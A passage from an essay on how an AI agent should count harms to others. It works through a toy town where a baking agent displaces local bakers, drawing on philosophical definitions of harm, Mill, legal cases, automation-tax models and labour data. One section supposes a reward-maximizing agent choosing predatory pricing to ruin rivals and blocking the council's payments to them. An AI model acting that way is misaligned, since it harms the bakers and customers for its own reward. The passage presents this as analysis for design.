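To deal with preemption, Richens and colleagues distinguish total harm from direct harm. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. The total harm is zero, since Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. Direct harm compares what happened with a case in which Alice steals nothing and Eve still does what she actually did, which was nothing. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so Alice has directly harmed him. In the town, with a rival opening the next day, the total harm to each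 baker is a single loss of 80 coins, and the direct harm is 80 coins a day.

Someone still has to choose between these figures. Richens and colleagues give two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals 1 dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing 2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. They use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because people tend to think only the theft harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that being free to choose the measure lets a modeller tailor the result.

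Their own definition uses a default level of welfare instead of a default action. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

A test for causation may hold some facts fixed as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, the rival firm did not take the bread market. If we hold that fixed and the agent stays out, the bakers keep their 200 coins, so the agent caused their loss even though the rival was waiting.

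Beckers and colleagues add a third condition for "strict" harm, that the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. A self-driving car that injures its passenger by swerving into a fence to avoid a deadlier crash does harm but not strict harm. The baking agent would also do harm but not strict harm if the rival would have taken over the bakers' other jobs as well as their trade.

Both definitions give different results for different defaults. This table assumes that the bakers find other work and that no rival is waiting.

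| Default | Harm to each baker, by Richens and colleagues' measure | Harm, by Beckers and colleagues' definition? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays out, and a baker earns 200 | 80 a day | Yes |
| The agent charges 4 coins, and a baker earns about 182 | About 62 a day | Yes |
| The agent competes as hard as it fairly can, and a baker earns 120 | 0 | No |

The definitions make the disagreement clearer, but neither determines which row is right, and both groups of researchers accept this. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, this plausibly harms the waiter, but in a country where nobody expects a tip it doesn't. Similarly, anyone who thinks a baker with thirty years of regular customers was right to count on keeping them will choose the first row, and anyone who thinks customers are free to leave will probably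 choose the last.

The two ways of setting the default give different results in some cases. Suppose the bakers have no other work and their income falls to nothing. If competing in the usual way is the default action, an agent that does so causes zero harm, but if the default is a level of 120 coins, the bakers' loss counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues' approach can therefore express the idea that nobody should fall below a decent minimum, whatever the normal rules of trade are.

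The definition that compares people with a default level does less well when somebody else makes up the loss. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice hacks Bob's credit card and a colleague then repays Bob in full. Bob ends up no worse off than the default level, so by this definition Alice has done no harm. If the town council repaid each baker's lost 80 coins, the agent would also have done no harm by this definition, though the direct harm would still be 80.

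Holding facts fixed can also assign too much blame. In another of their examples, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have fired, so the soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer therefore counts as having harmed the soldier, which Richens and colleagues find implausible. Holding facts fixed also makes the baking agent responsible when a rival is waiting.

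### Mill on fair competition

Perhaps the bakers who lose customers are harmed, but the agent does not wrong them. John Stuart Mill argued for this distinction in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that society may hold people to account for damaging the interests of others, but that such damage does not always justify interference. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment and wasted effort. In Mill's view, the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared this suffering, and society should intervene only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

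This rules out putting sand in a rival's oven. It also helps distinguish the harm done by spoiled flour from lost business, which the exemption for consequences of the task could not do. Mill allowed public controls to prevent fraud by adulteration, and a customer who falls ill from bad bread is in a very different position from a baker who loses a customer to a better loaf.

One reply is that the bakers' losses can matter even if they have no right to be spared them. Friends have no right to birthday presents, but we still have reason to give them. Similarly, perhaps the agent should give the bakers' 80 coins some weight, even though they can't demand that it stop. Mill's argument leaves less room for this than it first appears to, because he thought it better for mankind that people "pursue their objects undeterred by this sort of consequences", and a competitor who holds back to spare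 the others has been deterred. But Mill was defending a general practice, which doesn't rule out occasional kindness.

Mill's argument for free trade can cover a baking agent, even though the agent has no obvious claim to the freedom Mill defended for humans. Mill called trade a social act, which society may in principle regulate, and based free trade on different grounds from individual liberty. Restrictions on sellers are wrong, Mill wrote, only because they fail to produce the results people want from them. The argument therefore doesn't assume that the agent has rights, but it does depend on how competition turns out, which may be different when agents compete.

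### A rival school and a rival barber

English judges had reached a similar view more than four centuries earlier. In 1410 two masters of a grammar school in Gloucester sued a man who had opened another school in the town, and lost. Boston University School of Law's *Legal History*, a database of medieval cases, records that the masters had charged 40 pence or 2 shillings per child each quarter before competition cut this to 12 pence. Since 2 shillings is 24 pence, their fees had fallen by at least half, while the price of bread in the town fell by less than two-fifths.

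One of the judges, Hankford, said that there can be *damnum absque injuria*, meaning damage without legal wrong. If a neighbour builds a second mill and mine earns less, I have no case, but I do have one if a miller stops the water from reaching my mill. The same distinction applies between selling cheaper bread and putting sand in a rival's oven. Another judge, Hill, said that a teacher as learned as the masters who comes to teach children does something virtuous and charitable, and makes life easier for the people.

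The case was not only about competition, since the judges also noted that the masters had no legal property in their posts, and the chief justice thought that teaching children was a spiritual matter for other courts. But the idea lasted, and it appears again in *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, a dispute about someone who frightened wild ducks away from a neighbour's decoy pond. Chief Justice Holt contrasted this malicious act with opening a rival school, which may draw away the other school's pupils without doing it a legal wrong.

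Someone might open a rival business out of malice. Quimbee's *Tuttle v. Buck* summarizes the claims in a 1909 Minnesota case. Edward Tuttle ran a successful barber shop. Cassius Buck, a wealthy banker, allegedly threatened to drive Tuttle out of town, opened another barber shop solely to do so, and pressed people to use it.

In *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909), Justice Elliott wrote that drawing away a rival's customers with lower prices is generally fair competition. But he said it is a legal wrong to open a business solely to ruin a competitor, regardless of loss, intending to close once the competitor has gone. He compared this to highway robbery.

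Elliott nevertheless thought that Tuttle's complaint was too weak. Without its adjectives, it described an ordinary business. Tuttle didn't claim that Buck was losing money or planned to close the shop, and might have lost customers simply because he lacked capital, acquaintances or enterprise. Most of the other justices disagreed and let the case go ahead. They decided only that the complaint was sufficient, not that Buck had done what Tuttle alleged.

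At 2.50 coins a loaf, the baking agent's competition is clearly permitted. At 0.80 coins, a price meant to drive the bakers out of business, the agent looks more like Buck. But it plans to stay and raise its price, while the person in Elliott's example leaves once the rival is ruined.

### Is the ruin part of the plan?

Tuttle's case depended on purpose, as does the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. It allows an act with a bad effect if the act is acceptable in itself, the person neither wants the bad effect nor uses it as a means, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, foreseeing that civilians living nearby will die. Another kills the same number of civilians to terrify the enemy into surrender. Many people think the second pilot acts worse, even if the results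 are the same.

Even if it is unclear whether a baking agent intends anything, a designer can remove the bad effect of its plan in a simulation and see whether the plan still works. Suppose the town council pays the other bakers to stay open however little they sell. With γ at 0.9, selling the whole town's bread at 2.50 coins is worth 15,000 to the agent whether or not the other bakeries close, because customers prefer the cheaper loaf either way.

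Now suppose the agent sells at 0.80 for ten days, the bakers close for good, and it then charges 6 coins. It loses 200 coins a day at first and earns 5,000 a day afterwards:

−200 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ × 5,000 / 0.1 ≈ 16,100

If the council keeps the bakeries open and the agent can never raise its price, the plan is worth −2,000, so the closures are a means to the agent's reward. An agent that maximizes only its reward would choose this plan, worth 16,100, over honest competition, worth 15,000.

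A critic could say that the honest agent intends the bakers' loss too, since every sale it wants is one that a baker doesn't get. Philosophers have argued for decades about how closely two effects must be connected before intending one means intending both. A partial reply is that the agent in the simulation needs customers but doesn't need the bakers to lose any. If the town suddenly wanted 2,000 loaves a day, the agent could sell its 1,000 while the bakers sold theirs.

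The bakers lose the same 80 coins on the first day whatever the agent's plan, so a consequentialist would object to treating the plans differently. But the plans lead to different behaviour afterwards, because an agent that uses people's ruin has a reason to make sure it happens. The agent that needs the closures gains about 18,100 coins by blocking the council's payments, while the honest agent gains nothing by blocking them.

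The doctrine also doesn't excuse every foreseen loss. The good must still be large enough, and on many versions a person must also take reasonable steps to reduce the harm. Suppose each baker needs thirty days to find the other job. If the bakery opens without warning, each baker loses 120 coins a day for thirty days, or 3,600 coins in all. If the owner announces the opening thirty days ahead, while installing the ovens, the bakers can look for work before they close. Giving this warning is easy for the owner. Even if the displacement is unavoidable, the owner can prevent this part of the loss, so it is more like the smoke in the flat upstairs.

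### Whether Mill's argument still fits

Mill's argument relies on buyers being free to go elsewhere. The town's customers have that freedom as long as the bakers keep their ovens and skills. If the agent charged more than 3.20 coins a loaf, baking would again pay better than the other job, and some bakers would return. But if they have all sold their bakeries and moved away, the agent could charge 6 coins. Customers would then spend 2,000 coins a day more than before the agent arrived, and Mill's reason for tolerating the bakers' losses would no longer apply. So customers have an interest in the bakers being able to come back, even if the bakers have no right to keep their customers.

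The contest is also very unequal. Candidates in an examination differ in talent, but none can work day and night or make a loaf at half the usual cost. The reply is that fair competition never required equal rivals. Elliott thought that a barber who lost because he lacked capital had no case, and few people would let bakers sue a rival for having a better oven.

That reply is right about any one contest but less convincing if the same side wins them all. Losing is acceptable partly because a beaten competitor can try something else and also benefits from competition in other trades. A baker who takes the 120-coin job still buys shoes and clothes. If agents made everything the baker buys cheaper by the same proportion as bread, 37.5%, those 120 coins would buy what 192 used to, so the baker would be almost as well off as before. But if agents take that job too, Mill's benefit to the general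 public may continue for those who own the agents or have savings, while a baker with no income can't buy even the cheaper bread.

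## Losses that reach people through prices

Smoke from a badly placed oven harms the neighbours by getting into their flat. The bakers lose money only because the price of bread falls, and many economists treat this as a reason to leave such losses out of the calculation.

The smoke and the bakers' losses are both externalities, but the smoke is a technological externality because it physically changes what the neighbours get from their flat. Suppose the smoke does 30 coins of damage a day and a chimney would cost the owner 10 a day. An owner who looks only at profit skips the chimney, which leaves the town 20 coins a day worse off. The bakers' losses are a pecuniary externality, which changes only the prices at which people buy and sell. The bakers' ovens still work and a loaf still costs them 2 coins to make, but they have lost the customers who would pay 4.

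The coins that the bakers lose go to customers. Suppose the price fell from 4 coins to 3.20 and the bakers kept baking. Each would earn 120 coins a day, the same as in the other job, so together they would lose 800 coins and customers would save 800. That is the bakers' entire loss, because they leave for other work once the price drops below 3.20, and further cuts don't affect them.

The town's net gain of 2,200 coins comes instead from using fewer resources to make bread. A baker's loaf takes 2 coins of flour and fuel, plus time that could earn the baker 1.20 coins elsewhere. The agent's loaf takes 1 coin of resources, so the town saves 2.20 coins on each of 1,000 loaves. If the bakers can find no other work, their time has no other use, and the saving is only 1 coin a loaf, or 1,000 in all. Of the 2,000 coins the bakers then lose, customers gain 1,500 and the owner gains 500.

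### The argument for ignoring them

The argument that an agent can ignore losses like these has three premises:

1. Markets are complete and competitive. People can buy, sell or insure anything that matters to them, and no single seller controls the price.
2. Whatever one person loses through a price, someone else gains.
3. If people dislike who ends up with the money, the government can move it directly, which is cheaper than preventing the change.

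In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek (2019) describes how an economist might use the assumption about markets to defend job losses. If wages reflect the value of labour to society, a firm that saves on labour frees people to do something more useful. In the town, the 120 coins on offer elsewhere show that somebody wants other work done.

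The case for redistribution by other means comes from tax theory. Costinot and Werning (2022) explain in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that if a government could pay each person a fixed sum, or tax every good and every kind of work separately, it could redistribute without disturbing production, and the right tax on robots would be zero.

If all this holds, keeping the agent out is a wasteful way to help the bakers. They would keep their 800 coins, but everyone else would go without 3,000. If the agent opens and the council taxes 800 coins of the gains to compensate the bakers, the bakers lose nothing and everyone else is still 2,200 coins ahead.

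An agent that treated every loss through prices as damage would also find damage everywhere. If it buys more flour, other bakers may pay more for theirs, and if it buys less, millers earn less.

### The Kaldor–Hicks test

The council might never pay the bakers. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a change without requiring anyone to pay compensation. On Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the winners *could* fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Hicks's version requires that the losers could not afford to bribe the winners to give the change up. The baking agent passes both tests. The winners gain 3,000 coins, more than the 800 or 2,000 that compensation would require, and the bakers could not offer a large enough bribe.

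The obvious objection is that the test gives the same result whether the council pays the bakers the 800 coins or lets them go hungry. Large enough compensation is also rare in practice. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, estimate that wage supplements worth about $20,000 for the average displaced worker would help as much as their preferred tax on automation. These supplements would cost orders of magnitude more than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its program for workers harmed by imports.

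Defenders of the test can reply that people lose from some changes but gain from many others, so a society that accepts them all makes nearly everyone richer in the end. This has some merit, but the bakers' losses are concentrated. A baker who eats one loaf a day saves 1.50 coins from the new price and loses 80 in income. It would take about 53 savings of that size, across different goods, to make up for the lost income.

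The Kaldor–Hicks test also counts every coin equally. If a coin that a baker loses counts w times as much as a coin that someone else gains, the verdict changes at w = 3.75 or w = 1.5, the same weights as under Richens and colleagues' measure of harm. The table also shows the result if the owner is so rich that the extra profit counts for nothing.

| Case | Gains counted | Bakers' loss | Baking does more harm than good if w exceeds |
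|---|---|---|---|
| Bakers find other work | 3,000 | 800 | 3.75 |
| Bakers find none | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| Other work, owner's profit ignored | 1,500 | 800 | 1.875 |
| No other work, owner's profit ignored | 1,500 | 2,000 | 0.75 |

If welfare again depends on percentage changes in income, and the owner's coins count the same as the customers', w is about 1 for bakers whose income falls from 200 coins to 120. That is well below 3.75, the threshold above which the agent does more harm than good. If their income falls to 20 instead, w is about 1.9. The bakers then lose 1,800 coins in total, which lowers the threshold to 1.67, so the agent does more harm than good. On these assumptions, the answer depends mostly on whether the bakers can find other work.

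### Insurance that nobody sells

The premise that markets are complete is false, and this matters for the bakers. Suppose the town has ten trades in which everyone earns 200 coins a day. An agent will take over one of them, but nobody knows which. Each worker has a one-in-ten chance of losing 80 coins a day, so an insurer could cover the loss for a premium of 8 coins a day and break even. Most workers would probably want this insurance, but Korinek points out that workers can't fully insure against unemployment, for example because a fully insured worker would have less reason to work hard. Without insurance, workers in nine trades still earn 200 coins a day, and those in the tenth bear the whole loss.

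With full insurance, everyone would have 192 coins whichever trade the agent took. Without it, a displaced baker has 120 coins and a shoemaker has 200, so the baker needs an extra coin more. The fall in the price of bread still moves the same number of coins from bakers to customers, but the bakers lose more welfare than the customers gain.

Losses that reach people through prices can matter for efficiency as well as fairness. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when markets are incomplete or people have imperfect information, there are generally taxes and subsidies that would make everyone better off, even if the government can't create the missing markets itself.

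A small tax on agents, at rate t, does little damage because it deters only projects that were barely worth doing. This damage grows in proportion to t². In complete markets, the tax has no benefit to offset the damage. Where insurance is missing, however, the tax also shifts income towards people who need it more, and this benefit grows in proportion to t. If the benefit were 4t and the damage 50t², for instance, any tax below 8% would help and 4% would be best. The theorem doesn't establish how large the right tax is in any real economy, or that an agent should refuse a task such as baking because of its effect on prices.

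One partial substitute for the missing insurance is now on trial. RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, is running early tests of wage insurance for people who take a pay cut rather than leave the workforce, according to SAN's *Can Big Tech's biggest AI disruptors ease the disruption?*

Money may not fully make up for a lost job. Korinek notes that a job also provides companionship, structure, status and a sense of purpose, which people can't buy separately when they lose it. The loss also affects families and communities. The bakers' 800 coins include none of these losses. Korinek still thinks new technology can be worth having, but argues that society owes something to the workers it sacrifices for efficiency.

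### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi study another missing market, the market for loans. In their model, firms can automate only one of two occupations. Automation lowers wages in that occupation. Its workers occasionally get a chance to move to the other one, but moving may involve a spell of unemployment or retraining. Those who move are permanently less productive because some of their skills don't transfer.

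A displaced worker in this model expects income to fall sharply and then partly recover. It would make sense to borrow now and repay later, but lenders limit how much the worker can borrow. Firms decide how much to automate by comparing present and future profits at the market interest rate. They ignore that automation takes income from workers when those workers need it most. Firms therefore automate too much, even by the standards of a government that cares only about efficiency.

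The town example shows why borrowing matters. Suppose a 120-coin job comes up once a month. The agent can take all the customers at once, or take one baker's customers each month so that the others keep earning while they wait for a job. Each day that a baker stays open instead of being out of work, the baker earns 200 coins, and the customers and the owner miss out on 300. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if a coin for the baker counts for more than 1.5 coins for them. A baker with a loan could spread the loss over many years, so a coin today would be worth little more than usual. A baker who can't borrow and has no savings may be unable to pay the rent, so a coin today could easily count for more than 1.5 of theirs.

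Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed version of the model to the US economy, including changes in wages by occupation since 1980. In this version, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With the tax, the transition takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Displaced workers gain as much welfare as they would from consuming 0.80% more. By the same measure, other workers lose 0.19%, new generations lose 0.08%, and the overall gain is 0.20%.

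These effects are modest. In the simpler theoretical model, a tax combined with help for workers who change jobs can leave displaced workers better off and nobody worse off. In the fitted version, however, two groups end up slightly worse off. Its results support slowing the transition but not restricting it permanently.

### A tax on robots

Costinot and Werning consider a different limitation, which is that real governments tax income but don't usually tax bakers and bookkeepers at different rates. A displaced baker who earns 120 coins pays the same tax as anyone else on 120 coins, so the government can't use income tax to aim help at the people automation has hurt. It can change wages before income tax by taxing robots, because fewer robots mean more demand for the workers they would replace.

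In the model, people with many different skills work for ordinary firms, which also buy robots from robot makers. The best tax depends mainly on how robots affect wages at each level of income. An advantage of this approach is that it requires only a measurement of that effect, not a detailed theory of how robots replace people. In the 2022 draft, evidence on industrial robots in the United States gave a tax of 3.78% to 6.42%. The published version has a lower range, 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* The researchers had thought the tax might be large.

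They also found that the best tax can fall as robots improve, even while inequality rises. The 2018 version of Costinot and Werning's paper concluded that technological progress is always welcome, despite the limits on taxes. So the premise about redistribution is false in their model, but relaxing it justifies only a small correction. But the evidence comes from industrial robots, and AI agents could affect wages very differently.

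Taxes of this size matter mostly for automation that is barely profitable, and they would not save the bakeries. Even if the agent accounted for the whole cost of its loaf, a 7% town tax on the agent would raise that cost only from 1 coin to 1.07, while a baker needs to charge more than 3.20 to stay in the trade.

### When the firms lose too

A more recent model supports much stronger measures. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. When a firm replaces its workers with AI, it saves their wages, but the workers then have less to spend at every firm. The firm that replaced them bears only a fraction of the lost sales.

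The model has N identical firms. Replacing a person on one task saves a firm s and removes ℓ of spending from the whole market, of which the firm itself loses ℓ/N. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate k. The share of tasks that each firm automates is

(s − ℓ/N) / k

while the share that would give all the firms the highest profits is

(s − ℓ) / k

Suppose the wage for a task is 1 and AI does it for 0.30, so the saving, s, is 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay, and people spend half of their income in this market, so the spending lost per automated task, ℓ, is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. With seven firms and k at 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more at 35%. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for the group. Knowing about the problem doesn't help, because a firm that holds back alone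 gives up its own savings and still loses sales from the others' layoffs.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then compare policies. A basic income doesn't change the firms' decisions because it adds the same amount to spending however many people they replace. A tax on profits doesn't either, because the choice that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it. Retraining and giving workers shares in the firm both help, but usually not enough. An agreement among firms would break down because each would gain by breaking it. A tax on each automated task does work if it equals the sales that other firms lose, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the example the tax is 0.30, which would double the price of the AI.

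That is far from the single-digit taxes of the earlier models, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. The figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real economy. In the basic version, owners spend nothing in the market where they sell, and each firm produces the same amount whatever it automates. Lower spending therefore leads only to lower prices, which is how firms lose money in this model. Buyers get the same goods for less, but the paper's measure of welfare adds up only profits and wages, so it leaves out what they save.

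In the town, the trap depends on who spends the money. Customers have 1,500 coins a day more to spend in other shops. If the bakers find work, the bakers have 800 coins a day less to spend, so local spending rises even if the owner lives abroad and spends nothing in town. If the bakers find no work, they have 2,000 less, and the other shops lose 500 coins of trade a day unless the owner spends some of the profit there.

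### In defence of job destruction

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks such worries repeat an old mistake. His *In Praise of Job Destruction* points out that more than 90% of people in the Middle Ages were farmers and under 5% are now, yet the people who would once have farmed are not unemployed. People make things to trade for other things, so when they produce more, they also demand more. Objecting to a machine because it saves labour is like praising a child for breaking a shop window because the glazier gets work. If the window had not been broken, the shopkeeper would still have it and would have spent the money on something else.

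This is hard to dispute as an account of the last few centuries. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) adds that real income per worker in the United States is about 25 times what it was in the late 18th century, and that labour still receives about two-thirds of national income. The article also gives a reason to expect something similar from AI: when machines do a task very cheaply, people spend little on it and more on whatever machines still do badly. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs $4, and much of the difference pays for work that is still hard to automate.

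On this view, workers should hope that AI is *much* better than they are at the jobs it takes. The town example supports this. Suppose the agent spent 3.10 coins on a loaf instead of 1 and sold it for 3.15. A baker who matched that price would earn 115 coins a day, so all ten bakers would still leave for the 120-coin job and together lose the same 800 coins. But customers would save only 850 and the owner would make 50, for a net gain of 100. Baking would do more harm than good once w passed 1.125, instead of 3.75.

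Both defences concede points that apply to the bakers. Huemer accepts that when an improvement affects only one industry, the people in it are more likely to end up worse off, possibly permanently. AI Frontiers warns about speed, citing the Captain Swing riots of 1830, when English farm labourers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Places with more jobs of other kinds had few or no riots. The article also accepts that if machines did everything, almost all income would go to their owners, and how to share it would have to be settled politically. So the defence of job destruction in general is strong, but it depends on new work being available and doesn't show that any particular group of workers will recover.

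### How much displaced workers lose

The best-known measurements come from before AI. In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left distressed firms were still losing about 25% of their earnings several years later. For a baker, a 25% loss would be 50 coins a day, somewhat less than the 80 in the town example. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) studied American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Over their later careers, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

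Finding another job therefore limits the damage but usually doesn't undo it, and the loss roughly doubles when jobs are scarce. Beraja and Zorzi cite further evidence that earnings later partly recover, including for workers displaced by new technology. They also cite studies in which people who lost their jobs tried to borrow but often could not keep up their spending or pay for retraining.

It is uncertain whether other work will be available this time. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), projects that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers in declining occupations (the range is 6 million to 16 million) may need to change jobs, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a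 credential or certificate. These projections suggest that a displaced baker shouldn't count on finding the 120-coin job the next morning.

### Missing jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the newest evidence on AI and employment, a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute. The report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. The entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the economy as a whole.

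The report does not attribute all 1.5 million jobs to AI, and names higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Chalfant notes in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* that the backers of RAISE US include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Amazon. However, SAN reports that only philanthropic organizations fund the research arm of RAISE US.

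The size of the gap also depends on the baseline, much as an agent's impact does. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, had earlier estimated about 3 million missing jobs by assuming that the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 had continued. Output in these sectors has kept rising while employment has shrunk, which is what automation would produce. But in *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core*, Levanon calls AI a plausible contributor and says the data can't isolate its role.

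Other findings conflict. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarizes an older analysis from the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. In July 2026, Semafor's *Debatable* cited two newer results. A Stanford analysis found that early-career jobs in fields exposed to AI had fallen by 4.8% in a year, while a study by the company Ramp found that firms using AI had increased their workforce by 10.2% in the two years after adopting it.

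Both results could be right. The bakery's owner might hire two people to deliver bread, and a survey of firms that use AI would then record a growing business but not the ten bakeries that closed. Firms that adopt AI may also have been growing faster before they adopted it.

AI may also be lowering the price of some workers' labour without removing their jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in those where people use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was larger for the lowest-paid workers, and there was no significant effect on top earners. This is a single paper from an investment firm, and it covers only about the first two years of wide use.

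If the Burning Glass report is right that most of the missing jobs are ones nobody was hired for, many of the people affected are more like an apprentice who would have opened an eleventh bakery than like the ten bakers. The apprentice has no closed shop or lost earnings to report, so a scheme that compensated displaced bakers would pay the apprentice nothing, and an agent that added up the bakers' losses would leave out the apprentice's.

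## Which consequences should count

The apprentice who would have opened an eleventh bakery is easy to overlook, and the agent affects many other people even less directly. Cheaper bread changes when people go shopping, which changes whom they meet and eventually which children are born. No agent can weigh all of these effects, so it needs a rule for which ones to ignore.

In the AXRP interview, Filan compares a butterfly that changes the weather with a hurricane steered into a city, and the comparison shows why such a rule is hard to write. People care about the city, but the two cases also differ in how predictable the harm is, which doesn't depend on anyone's values. As far as anyone can tell, the butterfly is as likely to keep a storm away from the city as to send one there, while the person steering the hurricane knows where it is going.

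### Breakfast on election day

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure of impact relies on this second difference, because it compares the probabilities of its coarse variables rather than their outcomes. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins as a result. Armstrong and Levinstein don't count this as a high impact, because many minor things could have swung an election that close. If Alice's chance of winning is 50% whether the AI is on or off, the AI's impact on that variable is zero.

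This answer depends on how well the AI can predict the voter. If it knew how apricots would affect the vote, serving them would make Alice's victory nearly certain and have an impact of about 0.5. That seems right if the AI chose the fruit in order to choose the winner. But if the voter simply asked for apricots, the AI could lower its impact by tossing a coin between apricots and biscuits, which would be an odd way to handle a simple request.

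The choice of variables also matters. A list that includes the number of hurricanes each year but not where they land would not capture the effect of steering one into a city.

Another version of the measure bases impact on how easily someone could later tell that the AI had ever been on. By the same reasoning, a person who lived in nineteenth-century London and of whom no record remains probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal observer who learns random facts about the world in, say, fifty years. The fewer facts the observer needs before the odds that the AI had been on reach about ten to one, the larger the AI's impact. This would work well for an AI that takes over the world, but it works badly for smoke that leaves the family above the bakery coughing all winter, because that harm may leave no trace fifty years later.

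Armstrong and Levinstein also admit that many AIs could have a large impact together even if each one has a low impact. Suppose an old way of baking rye bread survives as long as bakers in any of 40 towns practise it. An agent that closes the bakeries in any one town barely changes the chance that the craft survives, but the craft dies out if agents do this in all 40. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call this a patch. It wouldn't help here, because each agent would plan as if the other 39 towns still had their bakers.

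### Six places to draw the line

A designer could use a simpler rule instead. Consider four effects of the bakery:

- Smoke from the oven does 30 coins of damage a day to the flat upstairs.
- A baker closes and earns 80 coins a day less in another job.
- The agent buys its flour out of town, so the local mill never hires its next apprentice. Whoever would have got the post earns 10 coins a day less elsewhere.
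- Thirty years later, nobody remembers how to make the town's rye loaf by hand.

Almost everyone would agree that the smoke should count, so any rule that ignores it has a serious problem. People disagree about the baker and the apprentice. The lost craft should probably get some weight, since nobody can bring it back.

| The agent counts an effect only if | Smoke | Baker's closure | Apprentice | Lost craft |
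|---|---|---|---|---|
| It follows within two causal steps | Counts | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| A careful person could foresee it | Counts | Counts | Counts | Uncertain |
| Someone loses at least 50 coins a day | Ignored | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Nobody can undo it | Ignored | Counts only if the baker leaves for good | Ignored | Counts |
| It breaches someone's right | Counts | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
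| The agent can identify who loses | Counts | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |

Causal distance is a natural first test of which consequences should count, but there is no fixed way to count the steps. Smoke leaving an oven, rising, entering a window and irritating someone's lungs could be one step or four. An agent could also add steps on purpose. If it paid someone to hire someone else to put sand in a rival's oven, the sabotage might be too distant to count.

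Judging consequences by size, with a threshold of 50 coins, gets the two main cases backwards, because it excludes the smoke and counts the closure. Lowering the threshold to 20 coins would include the smoke. But the agent harms the bakers one loaf at a time, at 0.80 coins a loaf, so a rule applied to each sale separately would exclude that harm at either threshold. Glover's example of the bandits and the beans shows the same problem.

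Reversibility is the only rule in the table that clearly counts the lost craft. It doesn't count the smoke, because the smoke clears once the agent moves the oven, even though the family can't get those evenings back. The rule also counts many irreversible effects that don't matter, such as someone eating a loaf or the butterfly changing the weather.

A rule about rights separates smoke from lost business, as Mill would have wanted. It does not cover the craft, because nobody has a right to a recipe's survival. It also depends on local law. If the town had once granted its bakers a monopoly, the agent's competition would breach their rights, though they would lose the same 80 coins.

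Under the last rule, about who is affected, the agent ignores the apprentice because several people might have got the job. It would also ignore the person who will fall ill from a loaf with unlabelled nuts, because it can't know who that will be, and this seems worse than ignoring the apprentice.

Foreseeability handles these four effects best, but mostly because it excludes so little. An agent that can predict its profits can also predict that the bakers will close. If the rule counts only what the agent actually foresees, it also rewards the agent for not looking for side effects. Courts have faced both problems.

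### Fireworks on a railway platform

In 1928 the Court of Appeals of New York considered a railway accident. Two guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a parcel out of his arms. It was about fifteen inches long and covered in newspaper, and nothing about it suggested that it contained fireworks. The fireworks exploded when they fell on the rails. The shock knocked down some scales at the other end of the platform, which hit a passenger named Palsgraf, and she sued.

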